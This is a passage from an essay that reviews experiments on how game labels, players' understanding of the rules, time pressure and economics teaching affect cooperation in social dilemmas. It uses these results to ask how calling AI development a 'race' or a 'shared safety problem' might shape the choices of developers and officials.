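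In an experiment with 98 people, the moral words had no effect on cooperation. They made people more willing to pay to punish a partner who had cheated, even when they had cheated in the same round themselves. In a second experiment, with 93 people, the partners also punished any participant who cheated while they cooperated, and the moral words raised cooperation. Mieth and colleagues suggest that experiencing punishment makes a norm matter more to people.

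The payoffs had changed as well, though. The program chose the size of each punishment at random between 10 and 90 cents, so the average was 50 cents if every amount was equally likely. Cheating a cooperator then brought 20 − 50 = −30 cents on average, compared with 10 for cooperating. Against a partner who cheated, cheating was still better (0 cents, compared with −10 for cooperating). Punishment had turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating was the better choice for a participant who thought the partner more than 20 percent likely to cooperate. The moral words had no effect on cooperation where cheating earned more, and increased it where cooperating was already the better choice. Mieth and colleagues want others to repeat the experiment, particularly with human partners, before anyone draws firm conclusions.

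### Experiments in which the name made little difference

Of the eleven studies that Bernold and colleagues list, nine compared a friendly name for the whole game, "Community" or "Teamwork", with another name or no name. Cooperation was higher under the friendly name in six of the nine. The gap tends to be smaller in the larger studies. It was 34.6 points among Liberman's 48 students, 18.5 points in Mollerstrom's experiment and 10.7 points among the 204 people in a prisoner's dilemma by Simon Columbus and colleagues. In the largest study, a public goods game with 528 people, "Teamwork" raised contributions by only 8.7 percent of what players could give, compared with "Paying Taxes", and the difference was just short of statistical significance. The comparison isn't clean because the games differ, but small early experiments often overstate an effect.

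Four of the studies compared a name with an unnamed version of the same game, and none of them found a significant difference. In one, *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Play* (2011), Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt had 117 people play a public goods game in groups of three. Contributions were, if anything, lower when the experimenters used the word "community". Mollerstrom attributes this to the participants' poor opinion of their own community. Names may still change expectations, because people who think badly of their neighbours may expect less when reminded of the neighbourhood. But the result does mean that the ordinary meaning of a name isn't enough to predict its effect.

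Bernold and colleagues ran their own experiment with 188 people in Zurich. They called a public goods game the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or the Game. They used the rules of Fischbacher and colleagues and gave each player 20 points. Participants played once, filled in the same kind of table, and then played ten more rounds with new partners each time. They also estimated what the others would give.

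| | Given in the single game | Given in round 1 of 10 | Given on average over 10 rounds | Expected from others over 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game** | 10.5 | 10.4 | 8.3 | 9.6 |
| **Community Game** | 11.2 | 11.8 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| **Wall Street Game** | 11.5 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| **Environment Game** | 11.9 | 11.0 | 9.6 | 10.0 |

The name made no significant difference in the single game or in the first of the ten rounds, but a difference emerged as the rounds went by. Giving in the Wall Street Game fell from 10.5 points to 4.6 by the last round, while giving in the Community Game fell much less. Bernold and colleagues had also measured how much each person cared about other people's earnings, and the more generous half kept giving in the Community Game, with 76 percent of their points in the first round and 67 percent in the tenth. Under the other names, generous people gave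 less and less, as players in such games usually do.

This looks like evidence that the names affect something besides expectations. Expectations in the first round were nearly the same under all four names and diverged only after players saw what others gave. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the word "Community" led generous people to act on their generosity whatever the others did. But in the tables of conditional giving, players in the Wall Street Game promised to match others' contributions more fully than players in the Community Game did, which counts against that explanation.

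Each name was used in only two sessions of about 24 people. Players changed partners every round, so one person's behaviour could spread to the rest of the room. One or two unusually selfish people in a Wall Street session might account for much of the decline. The statistical test behind the main comparison treats each person as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

A few results contradict the usual pattern. In a study of 52 people by Thomas de Haan and Roel van Veldhuizen, cooperation was 8.9 points lower in a Community Game than in a Banker Game. CESifo Working Paper 8600 (2020) reports a repeated game with leaders in which people contributed more under the name "Wall Street". Players may associate Wall Street with greed, but also with joint investment or with professionals who know how to make money together. Liberman's flight instructors expected the name to make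 no difference, and several later experiments found that it made none.

Eriksson and Strimling (2014) ran an experiment with 528 people, reported in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*. They argue that players who get no label for a game supply one from their own experience. One person thinks of a shared kitchen and another of a poker table, and they play accordingly. They add that if the rules strongly resemble one real situation, naming it may change nothing, because players have already thought of it.

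### "Race", "arms race" and "shared safety problem"

None of the experiments on Bernold and colleagues' list used the word "race" or "arms race", or a name like "shared safety problem". Pollsters and researchers have tested messages about an AI arms race in surveys, but respondents risk nothing by answering, whereas players in these experiments lose money if they misjudge a partner. For now, the effects of these names have to be inferred from experiments that used other names.

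"Race" probably resembles "Wall Street" and "Stock Market", since it suggests that everyone is out to win. Mollerstrom provides the best evidence that such a name reduces cooperation, but she compared "Stock Market" only with "Community", so she could not tell whether the first lowered cooperation or the second raised it. Bernold and colleagues also included a game called simply "Game". Over ten rounds, people gave slightly less under "Wall Street" than under "Game" (7.4 points against 8.3), a difference that was not statistically significant, and clearly more under "Community" than under "Game". On this evidence, persuading people to stop saying "race" might achieve little unless they adopt a more cooperative name instead.

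The effect of a name also depends on how sure a developer must be that its rival will be careful before it is careful itself. In the stag hunt between two developers, that threshold was 50 percent. Suppose each developer expected its rival to cooperate as often as the Stockholm students did, which was 26 percent of the time under one name and 45 percent under the other. Both developers would then rush under either name. With the larger shared payoff of 10, the threshold falls to one in nine, and both would be careful under either name. The name would decide the outcome only if the threshold lay between 26 and 45 percent. Outside that range, changing the payoffs or the evidence about the rival would do more than changing the name.

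The term "arms race" implies an enemy. The 2022 review of language effects cites an experiment by Terence Burnham, Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith in which calling the other player a "partner" or an "opponent" affected how people behaved in a trust game. But the term also reminds people of waste, danger and eventual treaties, which might encourage a government to negotiate. Richard Eiser and Kum-Kum Bhavnani found in 1974 that people cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma presented as an international negotiation than in one presented as business. That is an old laboratory result, but it comes from the experiment closest to diplomacy among those discussed here.

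"Shared safety problem" is close to "Community" and carries the same risk that Dufwenberg and colleagues encountered. Officials who distrust the companies, or companies that distrust the market leader, might take it as a request to let the leader stay ahead. In the laboratory, everyone hears the same name from an experimenter who has nothing to gain from it. In the debate about AI, the names come from competitors, and a firm that hears one rival say "race" and another say "shared problem" can't be sure which of them the others believe. If Mollerstrom is right that a name works by giving people a common signal, competing names may cancel each other's effect.

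In her experiment with turns, students who could see what their partner had done ignored the name. Developers who could inspect each other's work might do the same, so the name would matter most before there is any verification. Moral words for the choices may be more useful once verification is in place. Mieth's participants cooperated more when a choice was labelled "I cheat" only if partners punished cheating, but the label made them more willing to punish even when it did not change how they played. A treaty that called a secret training run cheating might therefore be easier to enforce, as long as it also penalized such runs.

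Names could influence people more in the debate about AI than in the laboratory. Every player in these experiments had the payoffs in writing, along with the name "Community" or "Wall Street". Most people who hear that AI development is a race are given no payoffs to check that description against. They may therefore assume the facts that the word implies, such as a finish line, a single winner and nothing for the runner-up.

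## Experiments on how well players understand the game

Players in the label experiments could see the payoffs, but people can read the rules of a social dilemma and still misunderstand them. Some players may cooperate by mistake, like some of the careful developers in the example with a hundred developers. If most cooperators are mistaken, explaining the trap will mainly teach people to defect. Economists have argued about this since at least 1995, when James Andreoni asked in the title of an article whether cooperation in public goods games came from kindness or confusion.

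### Generosity towards computers

In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) had people play with computers as well as with other people. Players had no reason to be kind to the computers, which can't benefit from money. The players still divided into the same types in both games, including conditional cooperators, who gave more when the computers gave more. Those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to cooperate more, and passing the usual questions about the rules did not guarantee that a player understood the game. Burton-Chellew said in the University of Oxford's *Giving money* that many so-called conditional cooperators appear to think generosity will make them money.

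In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) studied how 616 participants in Lausanne, mostly students, learned to play. The rules were those of the Zurich experiment, with 20 units each in groups of four. Everyone first played one round with three computers that chose at random. In that round, 82 percent gave something, and the average gift was 8.2 units. Each unit returned only 0.4 to the giver and the rest went to nobody, so the average player lost about five units.

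They then played nine rounds in fixed groups of four. After each round, some groups saw only what the others had given, some saw only their own earnings, some saw both and some saw neither. Contributions fell from 47 to 29 percent of the maximum among players who saw only what the others gave, and from 49 to 18 percent among those who saw only their own earnings.

Contributions fell 1.5 percentage points a round faster in groups that saw their own earnings as well as the others' contributions than in groups that saw only the others' contributions. Seeing her earnings should make no difference to a player who understands the rules, since she can work them out from what the others gave. Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that players were learning from their earnings that giving doesn't pay. The display might instead have made players who already understood the game think more about money.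 But everyone played another round with computers at the end, and the players who had seen their earnings had cut their giving to computers the most. That suggests they had learned something, since nobody who understood the game had a reason to give to a computer.

At the end, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible in a single round should base her contribution on what the others give. Only 25 percent correctly said no, while 72 percent said yes or sometimes. Burton-Chellew and Guérin suggest that many players mistake the game for something like a stag hunt, in which even a selfish person would match the others. If so, some of the 45 conditional cooperators among the hundred developers are also mistaken, and a lesson could turn them into rushers too.

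There are two reasons not to draw so strong a conclusion. First, when asked about their motives, 54 percent of players said they had wanted to make as much money as possible and 6 percent to beat the others, but 28 percent had wanted to avoid unequal outcomes and 12 percent to help the group. Second, the feedback showed players their own earnings but never those of their groupmates, so they could learn about the private gain from defecting much more easily than about the shared loss.

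### Can a quiz remove the confusion?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, responded to the Oxford experiment by training their players more thoroughly. Players had to answer every quiz question correctly before starting. Afterwards, only 2.5 percent in one experiment and 4 percent in the other failed a question about how to earn the most. These players gave significantly more when playing with people than with computers, and the mix of player types differed between the two games. Wang and colleagues concluded that concern for others, rather than confusion, is the crucial factor when people play with each other.

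Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that Wang's team had also asked the players in its second experiment the question from the Oxford study. Even after passing the quiz, 74 percent got it wrong. The two questions are very different:

- Wang's question supposes that the others have given 30 units in total, and asks how much to give in order to earn the most.
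- The Oxford question asks whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give.

A player can learn from the quiz that the answer to Wang's question is zero without understanding that it is zero whatever the others give. Strømland and colleagues think some players believe that their choice can influence what the others do in the same round. The Oxford question could mislead even people who understand the game, because a player's earnings depend on what the others give even though her best choice doesn't. So 74 percent probably overstates the confusion, and 4 percent probably understates it. Strømland and colleagues also cite a study of 2,042 people by Toke Fosgaard, Lars Hansen and Erik Wengström, in which about 40 percent incorrectly answered a question similar to Wang's, although they too had passed a quiz.

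Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, also objected that Wang's team had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so it can't show that the training reduced confusion. In a reply to Strømland and colleagues (2024), Wang's team argued that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

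Some players who understand the rules may match what others give because they think the experimenter wants them to. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, tested this with 259 students in Prague. They took unusual care to make the game clear, giving each player only one partner and a printed table of earnings, and having an experimenter check everyone's quiz answers. Some students then wrote down what they would give for each amount the partner might give, as in Zurich. Others did the same for each value of a random number unrelated to the partner, and 28.6 percent of this group still filled in a pattern that counts as conditional cooperation.

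In another version, students could avoid giving the eleven separate answers by naming one fixed amount or letting a computer choose within a range. The share of conditional cooperators then fell to 4.6 percent with the random number and from 65 to 39.7 percent with a real partner. Some students may have chosen the easier options only to save effort, which would make 39.7 percent too low, but their preference for conditional cooperation can't have been very strong if they gave it up to avoid filling in a form.

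The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Many players in ordinary experiments misunderstand the game, and the Zurich method makes conditional cooperation look more common than it is. But confusion can't explain all cooperation, because the carefully instructed students in Prague still gave 4.7 of their 10 tokens on average, and about two in five chose to match a real partner when they could easily have avoided it. Nobody has settled how much of the giving in an ordinary experiment would disappear if everyone understood the game. Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, estimated that factors such as confusion account for at least 40 percent of conditional cooperation.

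Researchers also disagree about why giving declines over repeated rounds. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, by Burton-Chellew and West, bases the claim in its title on 237 games. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012), however, reported that simple learning could not produce the kind of decline that economists attribute to conditional cooperators. If learning is the main cause, cooperation among people who misunderstand a race may fade with experience, even if nobody teaches them.

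### Knowing what pays you and knowing what pays the group

Most of this debate concerns self-gain understanding, which is whether players know which choice pays them most. Players can also fail to notice which choice would be best for everyone, which could reduce cooperation. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of understanding in 3,653 British adults who played a single public goods game online.

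Each player in a group of four had 10 tokens, and each token in the pot was worth half a token to every member of the group. After choosing how much to contribute, players answered two questions, each worth 50 pence: which contribution would earn them personally the most (0 tokens), and which would earn the group the most (10 tokens). The table shows the average number of tokens people gave, out of 10.

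| | Given by those who answered correctly | Given by those who answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| **Which contribution earns you the most?** | 6.13 | 6.61 |
| **Which contribution earns the group the most?** | 6.95 | 5.14 |

Players who knew which choice paid them the most gave about half a token less than players who didn't. This gap is small, since individual contributions typically differ from the average by about three tokens. Players who knew which choice paid the group the most gave 1.8 tokens more than those who didn't. Even players who understood that they would personally gain by defecting gave more than 60 percent of their tokens.

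These averages understate how strongly understanding is related to giving, because about 83 percent of the people who understood the private gain also understood the group gain, compared with about half of the others. Understanding the group gain goes with giving more, which masks some of the difference that understanding the private gain makes. The averages allow a rough estimate of giving for each combination of understanding, assuming that equal numbers played the two versions of the game and that each kind of understanding goes with the same change in giving whether or not a person has the other.

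| What the player understood | Share of players | Estimated tokens given |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 44% | 6.5 |
| Only what pays the group | 24% | 7.7 |
| Only what pays the individual | 9% | 4.3 |
| Neither | 23% | 5.5 |

On this estimate, understanding the private gain is associated with giving 1.2 tokens less, and understanding the group gain with giving 2.3 tokens more. If understanding itself caused these differences, the effect of a lesson would depend on what people already knew. Someone who understood neither gain would give about one token more after learning both, but someone who already understood the group gain would give less after learning about the private one. The heads of AI companies probably know what they would gain by rushing, but a lesson could still teach them something about what everyone loses.

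### Why this isn't the effect of teaching

Isler and colleagues compared people who already differed in how well they understood the game, rather than teaching anyone, so the difference in giving may have come from something else. A person who cares about others might pay more attention to what is good for the group and would have given more anyway. Dawes faced the same problem with the experiment by Kelley and Grzelak.

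Another problem is that players answered the questions after making their choice, on the same kind of scale. Someone who gave all 10 tokens and then carelessly answered 10 to both questions would be right about the group and wrong about the private gain, while someone who gave nothing and answered 0 twice would make the opposite mistake. Careless answers like these would produce gaps in the same directions as the observed ones, even if understanding had no effect on anyone's choice.

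Expectations may also be part of the explanation. People who understood the group gain expected others to give more, and people who understood the private gain expected others to give less. Expectations were closely related to what people gave, with a correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match). Perhaps seeing the private gain leads people to think that others will take it, as Frank and colleagues feared a lesson in self-interest would do. But players stated their expectations after choosing, so they may instead have based them on their own choices, assuming that others were like them.

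To find out what teaching does, researchers have to choose at random who gets taught. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) did this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* and found no significant change in giving among 93 students.

Isler and colleagues randomised how they presented the game, and this changed what players understood. Half the players began with 10 tokens each and could put them in the pot. The other half found all 40 tokens already in the pot and could each take out up to 10. The payoffs were the same in both versions. In the taking version, 62 percent of players correctly answered the question about private gain, compared with 44 percent in the giving version, but only 60 percent correctly answered the question about group gain, compared with 75 percent. Players who could take left an average of 6.1 tokens in the pot, while those who could give put in 6.6.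 Those who could take also expected less cooperation from the others.

In one of their analyses, Isler and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions once they controlled for the answers to both questions. This would be expected if the presentation worked by changing what people understood, but it is weak evidence, because players who could take also thought it more acceptable to leave nothing. A race may be closer to the version with taking, because a careful developer mostly refrains from doing something profitable. People in a race may therefore notice the private gain first.

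### More explanation, less understanding

Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, gave 935 British adults one of three sets of instructions for a public goods game and counted how many then answered both comprehension questions correctly. The short version had 202 words, and 43 percent of its readers got both right. The long version, in the style economists often use in the laboratory, had 730 words with formulas and worked examples, and 32 percent of its readers got both right. A third group got the short text and an on-screen calculator, where they could enter their own contribution and the others' average contribution to see what everyone would earn. In this group, 51 percent got both right.

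Trying out the payoffs with a calculator helped people more than reading about them, though half of those with the calculator still got at least one question wrong. The participants were paid volunteers who spent an average of 13 minutes on the whole study, and officials with an afternoon and a good adviser would presumably do better. But readers may still understand less of a long briefing paper with a payoff table than its author expects.

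In the 2018 study, people who understood the game didn't give significantly more or less than people who didn't, whichever instructions they had. This is less reassuring for teaching than it looks, because the study counted people as understanding only if they got both questions right. If one kind of understanding goes with more giving and the other with less, the combined measure can miss both relationships. In the 2021 experiment, by a rough estimate, people with both kinds of understanding gave 6.5 tokens on average, almost the same as the 6.2 everyone else gave. Earlier experiments that found no relationship between comprehension and cooperation may have missed one for this reason.

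### Quick decisions and slow ones

Even without new information, people might behave differently if they had more time to think. Dawes expected thought to bring moral considerations to mind and so increase cooperation. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported the opposite. Their participants gave more to a common project when they had to decide within ten seconds than when they had to wait at least ten seconds. They proposed that people get into the habit of cooperating in daily life, where it usually benefits them because they meet the same people again. In their explanation, thinking carefully lets a selfish person notice that cooperating won't benefit them in an anonymous game played once.

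However, many of the hurried participants missed the deadline (48 percent in one of the studies), and the effect appeared in individual studies only after the researchers left these people out. Leaving them out can create a difference where there is none. Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give 60 percent of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40 percent. Under time pressure, the slow half miss the deadline. If the researcher drops them, the hurried group appears to give 60 percent, while the group that had to wait gives 50 percent on average, a gap of ten points even though the deadline changed nobody's choice.

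Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) replicated the study in 21 laboratories. Among participants who kept to the time limits, they found a gap in cooperation of 10.4 percentage points, compared with 15.3 in the original study. But 66 percent of the hurried participants had been too slow, and when the researchers counted everyone, they found no evidence that time pressure increased cooperation. They concluded that the results fitted a selection effect from excluding participants who missed the time limits, and no real effect of time pressure.

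Isler, Maule and Starmer discouraged late answers by not paying for them, and 90 percent of the hurried participants met the deadline. With the short instructions, hurried people gave 7.4 percentage points more than people who had to wait, and excluding late answers changed the result little. With the long instructions there was no difference, perhaps because a page of formulas made everyone think carefully. The effect seemed to occur only among people who understood the game, which would make sense if thinking reduces cooperation by helping people see the private gain from giving less. However, the estimates for people who did and didn't understand the game had wide margins of error that overlapped a lot.

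Larger experiments by Isler and colleagues in 2021 suggested the opposite. Time pressure made no difference with a ten-second limit. When they then cut the limit to five seconds, hurried players gave slightly less (6.2 tokens) than those who had to think for at least ten seconds (6.5). Nearly all of the difference came from the version in which players could take tokens from the pot, where extra thinking time raised cooperation from about 5.8 tokens to 6.4. In the version with giving, extra thinking time didn't change the average, but it raised the share of people who gave nothing from 0.8 to 4.8 percent. Only 59 percent met the five-second limit, though Isler and colleagues counted everyone and most of the late answers came within a few seconds.

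Isler and colleagues note that meta-analyses have found a small effect of intuitive thinking on cooperation or none at all. They suggest that people have both selfish and cooperative impulses, and that the situation determines which is stronger. They recommend getting people to deliberate when a shared resource already exists and people are tempted to exploit it, as with antibiotics. This advice could apply to a race, but the gain in their experiment was only about half a token. Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in Public Good Games*, raise the possibility that time pressure confuses people, so a hurried gift may be a mistake rather than an impulse.

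### Thinking about the other player's move

A teacher can also ask people to consider a specific question, such as what the other player might do. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky had 80 Princeton students play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, sometimes knowing what the other player had chosen. When they knew the other had defected, 3 percent cooperated, and when they knew the other had cooperated, 16 percent did. When they didn't know, 37 percent cooperated.

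This is odd, because the other player must have either cooperated or defected. If people were only weighing up those two possibilities, the cooperation rate without information should lie between 3 and 16 percent. Many students would therefore defect in either case but cooperated when they didn't know which case they were in. Shafir and Tversky thought that people in this position don't fully work through each possibility. They may also act as if their own choice could affect the other player's, even if they wouldn't say they believe it. Strømland and colleagues suspect a similar belief in public goods games. This kind of cooperation can disappear when somebody goes through the cases one by one, as a game theory lecture does.

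Players don't need to learn the other's actual move for this to happen. In experiments published in 1999, Rachel Croson asked some players to predict the other's move before choosing their own, and they defected more than players who weren't asked. Predicting a move seems to lead people to look for the best reply to it. But the same question could make people cooperate more if they would otherwise ignore the others. Burton-Chellew and Guérin didn't ask their players to guess their groupmates' contributions, because they worried that this would prompt some to match the guess.

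The result also depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the race, working through the rival's moves removes a selfish developer's reasons for being careful. In the stag hunt version, a developer that was rushing because it hadn't thought about its rival might realize that it would rather be careful if the rival were too, which would give it a reason to find out what the rival intends.

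## Lessons and courses in game theory and economics

Game theory teachers usually have students work through the other player's possible moves one at a time, and the experiments on prediction suggest that this exercise can make people defect. *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* (Ifcher and Zarghamee, 2018) is the closest test of such teaching. In it, 276 first- and second-year students at Santa Clara University in California played four games for money, read a short lesson on a screen and then played the games again. Each student got one of three lessons at random, so the experiment can show the effects of teaching.

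In the prisoner's dilemma, the players got $10 each if both cooperated and $5 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $20 and the other got nothing. In the public goods game, each of four players had $20, and every dollar put in the pot paid 37.5 cents to each player. The students also divided $20 in a dictator game and in an ultimatum game, where the recipient could refuse the offer and leave both with nothing.

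One group read that economists assume everyone is self-interested and tries to get the largest payment, then saw this reasoning applied to the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Another group read how people had played those games in experiments. The comparison group read how economists write games down, with no hint about how to play them.

| Average before and after the lesson | Self-interest lesson | Lesson on how people play | Comparison lesson |
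|---|---|---|---|
| **Defected in the prisoner's dilemma** | 59% → 82% | 57% → 73% | 63% → 74% |
| **Put in the common pot** | $6.99 → $5.99 | $6.99 → $7.39 | $6.83 → $6.45 |
| **Gave in the dictator game** | $4.89 → $3.10 | $5.36 → $5.61 | $5.07 → $4.72 |
| **Offered in the ultimatum game** | $8.76 → $4.70 | $8.09 → $7.83 | $8.37 → $7.76 |

Defection in the prisoner's dilemma rose by 23 points after the self-interest lesson and by 11 points in the comparison group, so about half of the increase after the lesson probably came from playing a second time. The gap between the two increases was 12 points (p = 0.055), or 16 points among students who answered the questions about the game correctly (p = 0.015).

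If the students played only each other, the extra defection would lower their earnings. At the rates in the table, students who read the self-interest lesson would earn an average of $8.26 each before it and $6.64 afterwards. The comparison group's average would fall from $8.02 to $7.26.

Contributions to the common pot did not change significantly, but this is weak evidence that the lesson had no effect on them. The margin of error runs from a fall of about $1.76 to a rise of about 50 cents, relative to the comparison group, and students had given only about $7 to begin with. Ifcher and Zarghamee also point out that the lesson didn't discuss this game, and students may not have seen how to apply a lesson about two players to a group of four.

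The lesson didn't discuss the dictator game either, but giving in that game fell by more than a third. Since dictators don't have to predict anyone's choice, the lesson must have changed what students wanted, or what they thought was acceptable, and not only what they expected of others. Names like "Community Game", by contrast, made no difference to dictators.

Students who had read the self-interest lesson also gained nothing from it in the ultimatum game. They offered much less, but not all responders had read the same lesson, and the share of accepted offers fell from 82 to 66 percent. As proposers, these students earned $9.46 on average, about the same as the $9.73 in the comparison group, while their responders earned half as much ($3.64 against $7.27). The lesson had taught them that a self-interested responder accepts any offer, which poorly predicted how the responders they met would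 behave.

The lesson on how people actually play had almost no effect. Ifcher and Zarghamee find this unsurprising, because the lesson described experiments on other students, who probably behaved much like the ones reading it.

### Did the students just do as they were told?

The self-interest lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played" and explained how individuals should decide. Students who then played the same games again could easily have taken it as an instruction. They had even seen the recommended choice in the prisoner's dilemma worked out.

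Two results count against this explanation. Students gave less in the dictator game, for which they had seen no recommended choice. The lesson on how people play had the same heading and very little effect, although it gave readers no clear instruction to follow.

Students who had already taken economics or game theory defected more than the others from the start, but the self-interest lesson raised defection by 23 percentage points in both groups. By the end, 93 percent of the students with earlier exposure defected. If the lesson worked by explaining something new, it should have had less effect on people who had already learned it. It may instead have reminded them of a way of thinking they already knew, or led them to think it suited the situation.

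Ifcher and Zarghamee reply that teachers have authority too, so students in ordinary classrooms may also take an assumption about self-interest as advice. Similarly, an adviser could say "a rational player rushes here" as a description, and a minister may hear it as a recommendation. Still, the students in their study chose within minutes of reading the lesson, with a few dollars at stake, and Ifcher and Zarghamee don't know how long the effect lasts.

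Some evidence suggests that a short lesson can change behaviour outside the laboratory. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, describe an experiment by André Blais and Robert Young during a national election campaign in Canada. Students who heard a 10- to 12-minute introduction to a rational model of voting were 7 percentage points less likely to vote, other things being equal. In models of this kind, one vote rarely decides an election, so a self-interested person has little reason to cast it. This incentive to abstain resembles the incentive to defect in a large group.

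### Selection or training?

Most of the research on teaching and cooperation compares economics students with other students. Economics students often cooperate less, but that doesn't show that their courses are the cause. Suppose that 60 percent of final-year economics students defect in a prisoner's dilemma, compared with 40 percent of final-year history students. Economics teaching may have caused the 20-point gap, or the gap may have existed when the students arrived. Researchers call the first explanation training (or "indoctrination") and the second selection.

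Comparing economics students with other students in their first week shows whether the two groups already differed before the training. Comparing first-year with final-year students is a weaker test of training, because they are different people and some students drop out. Following the same students over time solves that problem, but a study also needs to follow students of another subject, since everyone may change with age. Even then, people who choose economics may be more receptive to its assumptions than the average person.

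The debate goes back to Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, whose high school students had given so much to a common fund. In 1981 they reported that graduate students in economics contributed only 20 percent of their money. Frank and colleagues report that other participants contributed 49 percent, while *Are Economic Majors “Indoctrinated” by Their Education?* (Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman, 2022) gives the figure as 42 percent. When Marwell and Ames asked what a fair contribution would be, more than a third of the economics students refused to answer or gave answers too complicated to classify.

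This result is weak evidence about teaching. The economists were in their first semester of graduate school, so the experiment can't show what graduate courses do. The comparison groups were high school students and undergraduates, half of them women, while the economists were probably mostly men. Men cooperated less than women in the experiment by Frank and colleagues. The rules may have mattered too, since the pot multiplied the money by more as people gave more. Dzionek-Kozlowska and Neneman suggest that this made players more afraid of giving alone. Gerlach (2017) notes in *The games economists play* that another team failed to replicate the result.

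Frank and colleagues had students meet in groups of three and then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the other two, in private. Two cooperators got $2 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a lone defector got $3 while the partner got nothing. When students could not make promises, economics majors defected 71.8 percent of the time and other students 47.3 percent. When they could promise to cooperate, economics majors defected only 28.6 percent of the time and other students 25.9 percent, although nobody could enforce a promise or find out who had broken one.

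To look for an effect of training, Frank and colleagues compared students at different stages of college in the games without promises. Among students not majoring in economics, defection was 53.7 percent in the first two years and 40.2 percent in the last two. Among economics majors it was nearly the same, at 73.7 and 70.0 percent. The gap was therefore 20 points among the younger students and 30 among the older ones. If the younger and older students were otherwise alike, about two thirds of the final gap already existed in the first two years, when some of the majors had taken only a few courses.

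### Two instructors and some lost envelopes

Frank and colleagues also compared the effects of different teachers on their students. One taught introductory microeconomics and heavily emphasized the prisoner's dilemma and how the need to survive often works against cooperation. Another, a specialist in economic development in Maoist China, taught the same subject from a standard textbook with less of this material. An astronomy class served as a comparison. In September and again in December, students were asked whether a small business owner who received ten computers but a bill for nine would report the mistake, whether a stranger would return a lost envelope with $100 in it, and what they themselves would do in each case.

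Students became more cynical, or less honest by their own account, most often in the first teacher's class, less often in the second teacher's, and least often in astronomy. Of the courses researchers have compared, the first teacher's is probably the most like a briefing on a racing trap. But Frank and colleagues reported no test of whether the differences could be due to chance. They also had only one class per teacher, so they can't separate the effect of the lectures' content from the effects of other differences between the two classes.

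Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) repeated the survey in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?* with two economics classes, a biology class and a psychology class. One of the economics teachers deliberately emphasised the advantages of cooperating. Answers became less cooperative on six of eight counts in the economics classes and on five of eight in the other two. Only two of the changes in the economics classes were significant even at the 10 percent level, and they went in opposite directions. To keep the answers anonymous, Yezer and colleagues compared class averages instead of following each student, so they may have missed small changes.

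They also objected to surveys in general, because someone who admits that she would keep the money may just be more candid than someone who denies it. To see what students actually did, they left stamped, unsealed envelopes in 64 classrooms before advanced classes began. Each envelope was addressed and contained ten $1 bills and a note about repaying a loan. Students in economics classes returned 18 of 32 envelopes, and students in other classes returned 10 of 32.

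The difference was significant only at the 10 percent level, and nobody knows who picked up the envelopes. Yezer and colleagues admit that here, too, they can't tell whether selection or training caused the difference. Returning a stranger's money also tests honesty, and the finder doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. Someone who returns a lost envelope might still rush in a race against a rival she distrusts.

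### Records of real donations

Frey and Meier studied real decisions by a much larger group. When students at the University of Zurich renewed their registration each semester, they could give 7 francs to a loan fund for needy students, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, or both. The records cover 28,586 students and 96,783 decisions between 1998 and 2001. Economics and business students gave to at least one fund 61.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent for other students.

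Much of the gap existed before students attended any lectures. Among new students, 68.0 percent of the economists gave, compared with 72.8 percent of the others. The gap came mainly from people who went on to study business. In *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, Frey and Meier (2005) looked at giving in the first two years, before students had to choose between business and economics proper. Of those who later chose business, 61 percent had given, compared with 73 percent of those who later chose economics. When Frey and Meier followed the same individuals over time, they found no sign that studying economics made them give less.

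This is strong evidence on selection and somewhat weaker evidence on training. Comparing each student with her earlier self relies entirely on students who changed their behaviour at least once, and they made only 31 percent of the decisions. Many of the others probably ticked the same boxes every time without much thought. The sums were also small, and students could give without trusting anyone.

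Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, studied similar records at the University of Washington. Economics majors there were less generous because less generous students chose the major, and their courses made no further difference. But non-majors who took economics courses became less likely to give. Perhaps the majors already thought the way the courses teach when they arrived, so the courses affected only the non-majors. Selection could also explain the result for non-majors, if students who were about to become less generous anyway were more likely to take economics.

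The Washington donations are a doubtful measure of generosity. The blog Offsetting Behaviour pointed out that the money went to an activist group, WashPIRG, and to a lobby for lower tuition fees, so a student might decline because she disagreed with them. In the comments on *Alas, Poor Yoram* (2011), a post on the blog The Big Questions, Bauman replied that economists had also given less in Zurich, where the money went to needy and foreign students. This supports the claim that economists give less than others, but not that training makes them give less, because Frey and Meier didn't find a training effect.

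### Following students through a course

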